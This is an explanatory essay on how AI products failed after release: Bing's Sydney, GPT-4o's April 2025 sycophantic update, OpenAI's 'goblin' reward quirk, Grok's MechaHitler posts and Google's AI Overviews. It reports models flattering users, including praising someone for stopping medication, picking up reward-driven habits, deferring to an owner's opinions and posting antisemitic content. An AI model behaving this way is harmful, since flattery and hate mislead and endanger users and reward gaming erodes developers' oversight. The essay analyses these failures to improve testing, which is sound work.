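She was less forgiving of Microsoft for not initially revealing that it had tested the chatbot in India. That secrecy may also have made the complaint harder to find, because a support representative who had never heard of Sydney could not recognize a report about it.

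### OpenAI's reported warning

Later in 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing its technology into Bing without training it further. According to an Ars Technica summary republished by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer-security response center, one of OpenAI's main concerns was that Sydney might give inaccurate or "unhinged" responses. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* places the warning early in 2023.

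Both articles rely on the *Journal*, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so neither independently confirms the other. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Ars Technica. A Microsoft spokesperson gave other reasons for the launch and defended the company's approach, but the article quotes no denial of the warning.

The sources may also have had reasons to favor one side, because OpenAI and Microsoft were partners that had become competitors. According to the same reporting, some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's release, and some employees complained that it had drawn attention away from Bing. Someone at OpenAI who advised a delay could have been worried about safety, competition from Bing, or both.

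The warning is plausible on technical grounds. Willison had already guessed in February that Microsoft had relied on a system prompt and skipped much of the training on human feedback that OpenAI had given ChatGPT. He based this only on the leaked prompt and the contrast between the two chatbots. OpenAI reportedly recommended more training on human feedback.

If the *Journal*'s sources were right, Microsoft had heard about the risk of unhinged replies before the launch and accepted it. Still, a general warning like this is much less useful than Gupta's complaint. A manager who is told that a model needs more training can ask how much more, or answer that every model could use some, but a transcript of the chatbot telling a customer that she is doomed is harder to dismiss.

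### Whether the Indian test had safety approval

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review powerful models before release. In its answer to the British government before the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product.

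Several later accounts claim that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without that review. In June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into Bing before testing it properly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied this. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes an excerpt from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. It says, based on insiders' accounts, that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell his board of directors.

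The *New Yorker* returned to the matter in April 2026, in an investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* reports that the investigation found Microsoft had tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without telling users or getting clearance from the joint board, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. The article adds that Microsoft first denied the test and later confirmed it.

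A month later, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She told a federal court in Oakland that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself posed a great risk, but she wanted the companies to get used to following their safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

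Sworn testimony, insiders' accounts and Microsoft's reported confirmation now make it fairly safe to say that the test took place before the board's review. The claim that OpenAI advised against the test has weaker support because it comes from the *New Yorker*'s reporting. None of these accounts establishes that Gupta was talking to GPT-4, though the dates make it possible. If she was, Microsoft's phrase "earlier models" would include an earlier version of the model it launched in February.

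A review also probably would not have prevented Bing Chat's behavior. A user complained during the test, so the board could not have read that complaint before the test began. The board was also looking for dangerous capabilities, among other things, and rudeness is not a dangerous capability. A review might have helped indirectly. If Microsoft had needed approval to expand from a small test in India to a preview in 169 countries, someone at OpenAI could have asked to see the Indian users' feedback.

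### Nadella's case for learning from release

On the day of the launch, before the trouble started, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had to develop along with human preferences and social norms, and that "you're not going to do that in a lab", as Fortune (2023) reported. After the launch, he told *Wired* that Microsoft had not released Sydney on the first day he saw it with GPT-4 because it first had to build a "safety harness". But he said Microsoft could not do all the alignment, meaning the work of making a model behave as people want, in a laboratory: "you have to align it in the world and not in some simulation".

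Nadella's argument is serious, and he was not claiming that laboratory tests were useless. In Fortt Knox's *Microsoft's Satya Nadella on Why the AI Push is His Most Important*, he also gave a commercial reason, that products improve through feedback from use, although he added that companies had to release them safely.

Some of the information a developer needs does not exist before release. For example, Bing called von Hagen a threat after finding his posts about it, which he could not have written before he had access. No one could know what people would do with a talking search engine until they tried it, and Microsoft's staff could not determine by themselves what tone the public would accept. Willison found Bing's outbursts hilarious, while Roose found his conversation with it deeply unsettling.

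Microsoft had also released the chatbot with some care. It admitted users in stages, required them to sign in, changed the product daily and began limiting conversations within two weeks. The preview exposed the fault before general release, and in that sense the method worked. A short preview may well be better than another year of simulations that leave out these users, if the worst result is a front-page embarrassment and a prompt repair.

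In an interview described by OnMSFT, the journalist Steven Levy told Nadella that one could argue Microsoft had released Bing prematurely and set off a "desperate cycle" in which competitors jumped in whether or not their technology was ready. A company that judges its release only by what it learns from it will overlook this harm.

The complaint from India supports half of Nadella's case. If it was genuine, a member of the public encountered the behavior in ordinary use while Microsoft's experts, as far as anyone outside the company knows, were still looking for other things. But Nadella's case also depends on the company learning from what users find. Microsoft had tried a chatbot with the public, and a user had reported the fault on the company's own forum. Eleven weeks later, Microsoft launched the new Bing, apparently without knowing about it.

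The complaint is even harder to reconcile with Kevin Scott's statement to Roose that conversations like his "would be impossible to discover in the lab". By February, a tester could have copied Gupta's side of the conversation by comparing the chatbot to Sophia, objecting to its answer and threatening to report it. This would have taken a few minutes, and fifty differently worded versions would have taken an afternoon. Microsoft needed a real user to think of the conversation, but it could have repeated it without users in 169 countries. Once someone had thought of von Hagen's case, staff could have tested even that by putting up a web page criticizing Bing and then asking Bing about the page's author.

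A single thread on a support forum is easy to overlook, and this one looks more important now than it could have in November. But Microsoft was running the test to collect feedback, so the lack of complaints Parakhin described should have made his team suspicious. Hardly any product runs for a year in several countries without someone complaining that it was rude. If a feedback system for an experimental chatbot contains no such complaints, the most likely explanation is that people are complaining somewhere else.

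Microsoft responded to users of the February preview because they had an audience. They posted screenshots on Reddit and Twitter, journalists repeated them, and Microsoft announced changes within days. Gupta had only the forum, so for her complaint to have the same effect, Microsoft would have had to tell its support staff that Sydney existed and give them a contact on the Bing team who wanted to hear such complaints.

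## GPT-4o in April 2025

Before OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, it knew that some of its own testers were uneasy, whereas Microsoft had not known about the complaint from India. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI published two accounts of the mistake. They included the results of the main tests, which Microsoft never published for Tay or Bing Chat.

GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT since May 2024, and OpenAI updated it every few months. According to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a change to its default personality reached a very large number of people almost at once.

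### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24 and finished on April 25. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI said the update improved memory and problem-solving and made "subtle changes" to the way the model responded.

The changes seemed obvious to users. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes one person who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another user proposed selling excrement on a stick, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*. A third asked about his IQ in deliberately misspelled English,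 and ChatGPT estimated it at 130 to 145.

Some replies were more worrying. A Reddit user who had stopped taking medication reported that ChatGPT answered, "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* also describes a screenshot in which the chatbot praised someone for getting angry at a person who had asked for directions. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes an example in which ChatGPT congratulated a user on taking control after the user claimed to have stopped taking medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls.

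An account that often criticizes AI posted the message about radio signals as a demonstration, so the message is evidence of how the model behaved but not of harm to a patient. OpenAI declined to comment on the Reddit case but did not dispute the general pattern. In its longer explanation, published on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update had validated users' doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

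OpenAI watched the early feedback for two days and decided by Sunday, April 27, that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt. Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new versions. The old one included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". On Monday, April 28, the company began restoring an earlier version of the model, starting with free users. The rollback took about 24 hours.

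Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, initially blamed unintended effects of the system prompt launched with the update. OpenAI later confirmed that the instruction about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and other observers said it had been in the prompt much longer. Mikhail Parakhin, who had since left Microsoft, suggested that prompting could not easily undo the change because training had built the flattery into the model (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). The new prompt helped temporarily, but OpenAI had to replace the model.

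### How several improvements became a fault

OpenAI usually updates a model by testing many small changes to its training separately, then combining the promising ones. The candidates for the April update included better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually.

One of the changes was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The signal was sensible to try because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

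An invented example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan, and the main signal gives honest criticism 8 points and warm praise 5, so training favors criticism. User ratings would give the criticism 4 points and the praise 9. If user ratings count for a quarter of the total, criticism scores 7 and praise 6, so training still favors criticism.

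Now suppose a different change, such as newer training data, adds 1.5 points to praise. On its own, this change also looks safe, because criticism still scores higher, 8 to 6.5. But with both changes, praise scores higher, 7.5 to 7, and the training starts to reward flattery. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this. OpenAI has not published its actual signals or weights, which are certainly more complicated.

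ChatGPT's memory feature, which lets it use information from a person's earlier conversations, may have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that memory increased the effects of sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase.

The company called this an early assessment. Employees later told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, more simply, that the training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. That explanation is plausible, and it agrees with the company's on the most important point. But neither account includes the obvious check of retraining the same model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared.

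### What each test reported

OpenAI's offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good, including those for behavior. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a launch specifically tracked sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec, its written rules for how models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a chatbot copies the user's attitude, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

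OpenAI could have had a test for sycophancy by then. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and several AI experts were astounded that OpenAI had none ready. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy", but he also asked what they would have revealed. The update might also have passed a test with a few crude questions about flattery.

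The safety evaluations did not stop the update either. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had narrowed a large number of candidates to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. Most of its safety evaluations that could block a launch concerned direct harm by a malicious user, though they also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Those questions might resemble a message from someone asking whether to stop taking a drug, but they are rather different from a message by someone who has already stopped and wants praise.

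OpenAI reserved red teaming for its most advanced models and for products that introduced new risks. It has not mentioned red teaming the April update, which probably did not qualify because the company expected it to be fairly subtle.

OpenAI reported only that the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the best performer among the versions tested was one that staff came to call HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day.

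The expert spot checks were the only tests that raised doubts. Some of the testers said the model "felt" slightly off.

### Why approval could not reveal the fault

Flattery is hard to detect in an A/B test scored by approval, because people usually enjoy it. Someone who hears that his business plan is brilliant has no reason to complain that day. If the business fails months later, the test will have ended, and he will not go back to change his rating.

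Testing with more users would not have solved the problem, because approval did not measure whether the advice was good. If 60 percent of people approve when the old version criticizes a bad plan, and 75 percent approve when the new version praises it, a test with a thousand users would show an improvement of about 15 percentage points. A test with a million would show the same improvement with less random error, which would make the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

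OpenAI had also trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result. A model trained to win approval will probably do well on a test of approval even if its answers have become worse.

The number of people returning each day has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show why they return. OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That must often be true, but people also return to someone who admires them.

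It is still strange that users in the A/B test liked HH when the public started mocking it almost immediately. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so perhaps most people went on liking HH while a minority objected. Average ratings can rise even when some users are appalled.

The public could also compare replies, which people in the A/B test normally could not. A user may enjoy being told that he has an exceptional mind and press thumbs-up. If he then sees on X that ChatGPT has told hundreds of strangers the same thing, he will probably think less of the compliment. This would explain how quickly opinion turned, but nobody has tested it.

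Emmett Shear, who had been OpenAI's chief executive for three days in 2023, thought the problem went well beyond one company. In posts quoted by VentureBeat, he called sycophancy the inevitable result of using A/B tests to shape chatbots' personalities. His argument is persuasive if developers score the tests by user approval, but A/B tests can measure other things. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI measured how many replies in a random sample from early A/B tests were sycophantic (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). This measurement still used real users' questions but did not depend on their approval.

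### The decision to overrule the testers

OpenAI then had to decide whether to rely on the numbers or the testers. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how clear a warning OpenAI ignored. According to the company, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

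The two accounts may differ partly in wording, because a tester who calls a chatbot's tone too flattering is describing sycophancy even if she does not use the word. But the claim that nobody flagged sycophancy is harder to reconcile with a Slack channel about it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not quote the messages or report which decision-makers read them, so the team may have understood the fault better than the people who approved the launch.

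OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching. Expert testers are few, they have their own tastes, and they may dislike a new version just because they are used to the old one. If one person's unease could stop any update, OpenAI would release very few. The company also had evidence from users, who seemed to disagree with the testers.

However, OpenAI said the spot checks were meant to catch problems that automated evaluations and A/B tests might miss, so good results on those tests seem to have been a poor reason to dismiss what the spot checks had found. Willison reached much the same conclusion from OpenAI's account, writing that the biggest mistake appeared to be trusting the numbers over the testers.

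OpenAI could also have settled the disagreement with a test that took a day or two. It could have asked the uneasy testers for the conversations that bothered them, then run the same messages through the old and new versions several times each. A few dozen pairs of replies would probably have shown whether the new version praised bad ideas more often. Managers would then have had a result, rather than a feeling, to compare with the A/B test.

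### The version that OpenAI restored

The rollback removed HH but not ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI returned to a late March version that staff called GG. On April 27, Altman had already written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. GG was one of those updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an earlier version would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

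There were signs of trouble before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surprising number of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI released GG only on March 27, so some of these people may have been using an earlier version.

If a developer's A/B tests compare each new version only with the previous one, the model can become steadily more flattering through changes that each look too small to cause alarm. Running the same test on the new version and on versions from a year earlier would show the total change.

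OpenAI's later measurements suggest that the restored model still had a considerable problem with sycophancy. On an offline evaluation where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, which is 64 percent lower. Early A/B tests agreed fairly well with this result. The rate of sycophantic replies with GPT-5 was 69 percent lower for free users and 75 percent lower for paying users. These figures compare GPT-5 with the GPT-4o that remained in ChatGPT after the rollback, not with HH.

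The restored version matters more than HH for judging possible harm, because HH was available for only a few days. The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to the hospital and three who died. These cases do not prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and few can have involved HH alone. But they are a reason not to assume that the rollback solved the problem. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

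### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight, improve its announcements of small updates, and offer an opt-in preview, or "alpha" phase, before some launches.

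The GPT-5 results show that OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy. OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in GPT-5's training. This directly addressed the suspected cause, but if OpenAI used the same scoring method for training and testing, GPT-5 may have learned to score well while still flattering users in ways the method did not detect. The A/B figures don't rule this out, since OpenAI may have used a similar grader for them.

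In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer because some users found it cold and missed the old chatbot. OpenAI announced the update, though it called the changes subtle, and reported that its new internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement. In April, OpenAI had not prominently announced its subtle update to GPT-4o and had no sycophancy test to report. The August announcement gave no scores, so outsiders could not verify the result.

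OpenAI later tested for related problems. Its October 2025 *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance. By 2026, the company was also using prompts that resembled production traffic to estimate how often a new model would break its rules in ordinary use, as described in *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

OpenAI only partly kept its promise about announcements. Its May account said that notes on small updates would explain known limitations, and the notes on a June 2025 voice update did list some. But its 2026 notes on changes to the style of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 Instant described improvements and mentioned no weaknesses in the new behavior. One of these updates, in March 2026, reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". OpenAI did not explain where the habit came from, but teasing the next answer encourages users to continue the conversation,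 much as HH did.

The other promises are difficult to check. The release notes through May 2026 mention no opt-in alpha phase, although one could have taken place without being listed. A blocked launch may also never become public. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. That is evidence of closer attention after release, but the checks before release had not stopped the update.

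OpenAI's commercial incentives had not changed much either. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. HH had won its A/B test partly because it brought people back every day. If a tester had objected to a similar version in late 2025, stopping its release would have depended on OpenAI enforcing the new blocking rule it had described in a blog post.

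### The goblin habit

OpenAI later found another odd behavior that came from a reward signal. After it launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175 percent, but they did not consider this especially alarming. After GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, users and staff noticed a larger increase, and the company investigated further.

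OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins. Its responses contained nearly 80 times as many mentions each, on average, as ChatGPT's other responses. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, a pattern OpenAI found in 76.2 percent of the datasets it examined.

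The signal applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but the habit also increased when it wasn't. OpenAI thinks learning in one setting spread to the others. The company may then have reinforced the habit by reusing some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples in later training.

Mentioning goblins in metaphors is much less serious than praising someone for stopping their medication, and it is far easier to measure, because a program can count the word. Even so, OpenAI took about four months after first measuring the habit to trace it to the reward. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, whose training examples contained many more goblins. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. This time the company acted on what employees noticed and added an instruction to suppress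 the goblins.

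## Grok and Google's AI Overviews

The flattery in GPT-4o and the goblins in later models came from training, so a tester who examined the model alone could in principle have found either. But even a perfect test of the model alone will miss a fault in the system prompt, the web pages a search tool adds, or the code that assembles the text the model reads.

xAI's Grok had several faults of this kind in 2025. People on X, the social network formerly called Twitter, summon Grok by typing "@grok" in a post, and the bot replies in public. For each reply, the model reads xAI's instructions and other people's posts, and it can also search the web.

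### An unauthorized instruction in May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up false claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when users had asked about something else. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also repeatedly mentioned a chant once used in protests against apartheid. In a statement quoted by Neowin (2025), xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The person, whom the company did not name, had bypassed its review process for prompt changes.

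xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Grok also questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll that May, but according to The Decoder (2025), xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

The person who changed the prompt avoided the review altogether, so better test questions would not have helped. xAI needed software that blocked the release of any prompt that had not passed its checks. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised extra measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish its system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock, but Grok was praising Hitler less than eight weeks later.

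### Old instructions in July 2025

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, the company instructed Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. It also instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. By the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) was reporting users' complaints in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

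In much worse posts that day, Grok claimed that a woman in a screenshot was celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods, and linked her to an X account with the surname Steinberg. It wrote "Every damn time" about the surname, and when users asked what that meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok, dated 2021, four years before the floods. A user then asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, and Grok answered Adolf Hitler. It also called itself MechaHitler, after a video-game character. Jewish Insider reported that Grok also described how to break into an X user's house and assault him.

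xAI disabled the bot that afternoon and published an explanation several days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the company had updated some code that ran before the model received a post. The update unexpectedly restored a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that the developers had retired but not deleted. The software added them to the text the model read for 16 hours.

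Staff ran ablations to find out which instructions were to blame, removing parts of the text and checking whether the behavior changed. They identified three lines, which told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. As a result, when a thread already contained hate speech, the bot wrote more of it.

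ChatGPT's system prompt had contained a similar instruction to match the user's vibe, though OpenAI concluded that it hadn't caused the flattery in April. A ChatGPT user is normally alone with the model, so it has only that person's vibe to match. On X, anyone can join a thread, including neo-Nazis, whose tone Grok could then match. A tester who tried Grok's old instructions in a friendly private conversation would probably have seen nothing wrong.

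xAI says it does test for this. According to its statement, it evaluates each new language model by itself, then connects it to the bot and runs end-to-end tests, which exercise the whole product as users encounter it. These include trying the system prompt against the range of people found on X. That is the right sort of test, but xAI has not said whether the code change of July 7 went through it. Perhaps staff regarded the change as routine engineering that would not affect Grok's replies.

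Outsiders have little evidence to check xAI's description against. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and that it gave no details of the internal evaluations it claimed to have done. Senator John Hickenlooper's office made the same complaint in a press release announcing that he and 15 other senators had demanded answers from the company.

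The measures promised in May did not prevent the July failure. Publishing the system prompt let people read the weekend's new instructions, but not the old ones, which came in through the code. Staff noticed the bad replies on the morning of July 8, but the bot kept posting until 3:13 p.m.

### Objections to xAI's account

Some of Grok's antisemitic replies came before the code change late on Monday, so that update cannot explain them. Swindle's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* describes replies that Gizmodo had reported on Sunday, July 6. A user had asked whether a particular group ran Hollywood and put subversive themes into films. Grok answered yes, named Jewish executives, and linked their supposed dominance to progressive content. That reply was much milder than Tuesday's posts, though, and the user had asked a leading question.

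xAI had also been trying to make Grok less politically correct. The Forward's *Calling itself ‘MechaHitler,’ Elon Musk’s AI tool spreads antisemitic conspiracies* linked the posts to that aim, and one of the three retired lines closely resembles the instruction that xAI had deliberately added over the weekend. xAI removed the new instruction on Tuesday, so someone there presumably suspected it.

xAI's intentional changes shifted Grok's political answers. Grok had earlier said that right-wing political violence in America since 2016 had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence. NPR says this is true, but Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media". After the prompt changed, the *New York Times* tested Grok again and found that it associated the left with more violent incidents. By July 11, according to The Decoder, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers further right on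 more than half of the *Times*'s questions, although it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. Tests before release might not have flagged this shift, because a developer who wants a less politically correct chatbot will count some movement in that direction as success.

Still, the weekend instruction was probably not enough to produce MechaHitler by itself. Grok had been running with it since at least Sunday, and no posts reported before Tuesday were as extreme as that day's. After xAI's apology, The Decoder found that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements if empirical evidence supported them.

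A group of House members questioned whether the instructions were the real problem. They wrote that if Grok readily produced Nazi ideology once certain filters were gone, a reasonable observer might conclude that the bias was in its training data and the model itself. In August, xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied that the episode was "a bug, plain and simple". She said the company had not altered the model and that its other services had worked normally.

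Her reply explains why the behavior started on July 8, but it does not answer the House members' question of why this model praised Hitler when told to match the tone of a thread. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) thought it likely that both the instructions and the training contributed. xAI could have tested whether the training contributed by giving the same instructions and threads to another company's model. If that model had declined to praise Hitler, Grok's training would have been part of the cause.

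There is also some doubt about which model was running. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* describes a theory from Wyatt Walls, who experiments with language models, that xAI had put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. Walls noticed that the bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4, it turned out, often consulted Musk's posts. This evidence is suggestive but weak. If Walls was right, xAI left out a relevant change when it said the fault was independent of the underlying model.

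Musk put some of the blame on users. He said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and PC Gamer quotes him attributing this to "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok, much as 4chan users had goaded Tay, but Engadget notes that Grok made some of the Nazi references unprompted.

The code change probably set off the worst posts, but xAI has not shown that it was the only cause. The company named the three lines but did not publish its ablation results. A more informative experiment would have run the same threads with the weekend instructions alone, the old instructions alone, both together, and neither.

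### Grok 4's surname

xAI announced Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the posts. Users soon found that if they asked the new model for its surname, it could answer "Hitler". Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025) shows a test from July 13 by a user named Riley Goodside, on a version that cost $300 a month.

xAI explained the cause in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet for one and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. The publicity about the first failure had thus caused another. A tester who asked the same question on July 7 could not have seen this answer, because the meme did not exist yet. Bing Chat had done something similar when it found von Hagen's posts about it, but he was one user, and anyone could ask Grok its surname.

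The same statement described a fault that testers could have found before launch, since it did not depend on any recent event. When someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and searched for what Musk or xAI had said, to agree with them. A tester could have asked for Grok 4's opinion on a few controversial subjects and read its list of searches.

xAI dealt with both faults by adding instructions. The Decoder (2025) quotes one requiring Grok's answers to come from "independent analysis" rather than the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity, and to avoid searching for them. Harwell (2025), in *xAI will "Stick a band aid" on Grok chatbot*, reports that the computer scientist Talia Ringer had expected xAI to make only superficial repairs. For the surname,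 a narrow rule was reasonable, since Grok had no need to look up its own name. But the rule did nothing about jokes on other subjects.

### Rocks and glue in AI Overviews

Google had run into that more general problem a year earlier, in May 2024, when it introduced AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. AI Overviews is a search feature, not a chatbot. A language model writes a short answer to the user's query, which appears above the usual results with links to web pages. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which Google recommended eating rocks or using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

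Google says it built AI Overviews to show only information backed up by top web results, to stop the model from making things up, and that this generally works. The errors usually came from misreading the query, misreading a web page, or having few good pages to use.

Before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked Google "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly any serious pages discussed the question either, a situation Google calls a "data void". However, a geological software company had republished a satirical article on the subject on its website. The model based its answer on that page, and the overview linked to it, as Google intended it to do with the sources it found.

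Before launch, Google red-teamed AI Overviews, evaluated it on samples of typical queries, and tried it on a share of real search traffic. A sample of typical queries is unlikely to include one about eating rocks. After launch, Google also saw nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, which people had less reason to make before the feature was famous.

The glue answer is harder to blame on a strange question, because plenty of people must have trouble with cheese sliding off their pizza. Google attributed this type of advice to sarcastic or trolling posts in discussion forums. Its testers could have looked for such errors by collecting a few hundred satirical articles and forum jokes, writing the question each one appeared to answer, and checking whether the overview repeated the joke.

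Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on the use of forum posts that could mislead. It also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview had led to a violation of its content policies. That figure counts answers that were harmful, obscene or otherwise against the policies, so it is a poor measure of how often overviews were merely wrong. Google gave no number for accuracy and said only that overviews were on par with featured snippets, an older feature that displays extracts from web pages.

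Google's one legitimate complaint about the evidence was that many of the screenshots were fake, including some that showed dangerous advice about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. Google said those overviews had never appeared.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

For weeks in the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was getting worse. In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. Willison (2026) observed that the models themselves had not caused the problem. The failure involved no insults or threats, but Anthropic gave a fuller account of what its tests had missed than xAI or Google did.

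On March 4, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long delays made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic considered this a good trade, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss in quality, and it reversed the change on April 7.

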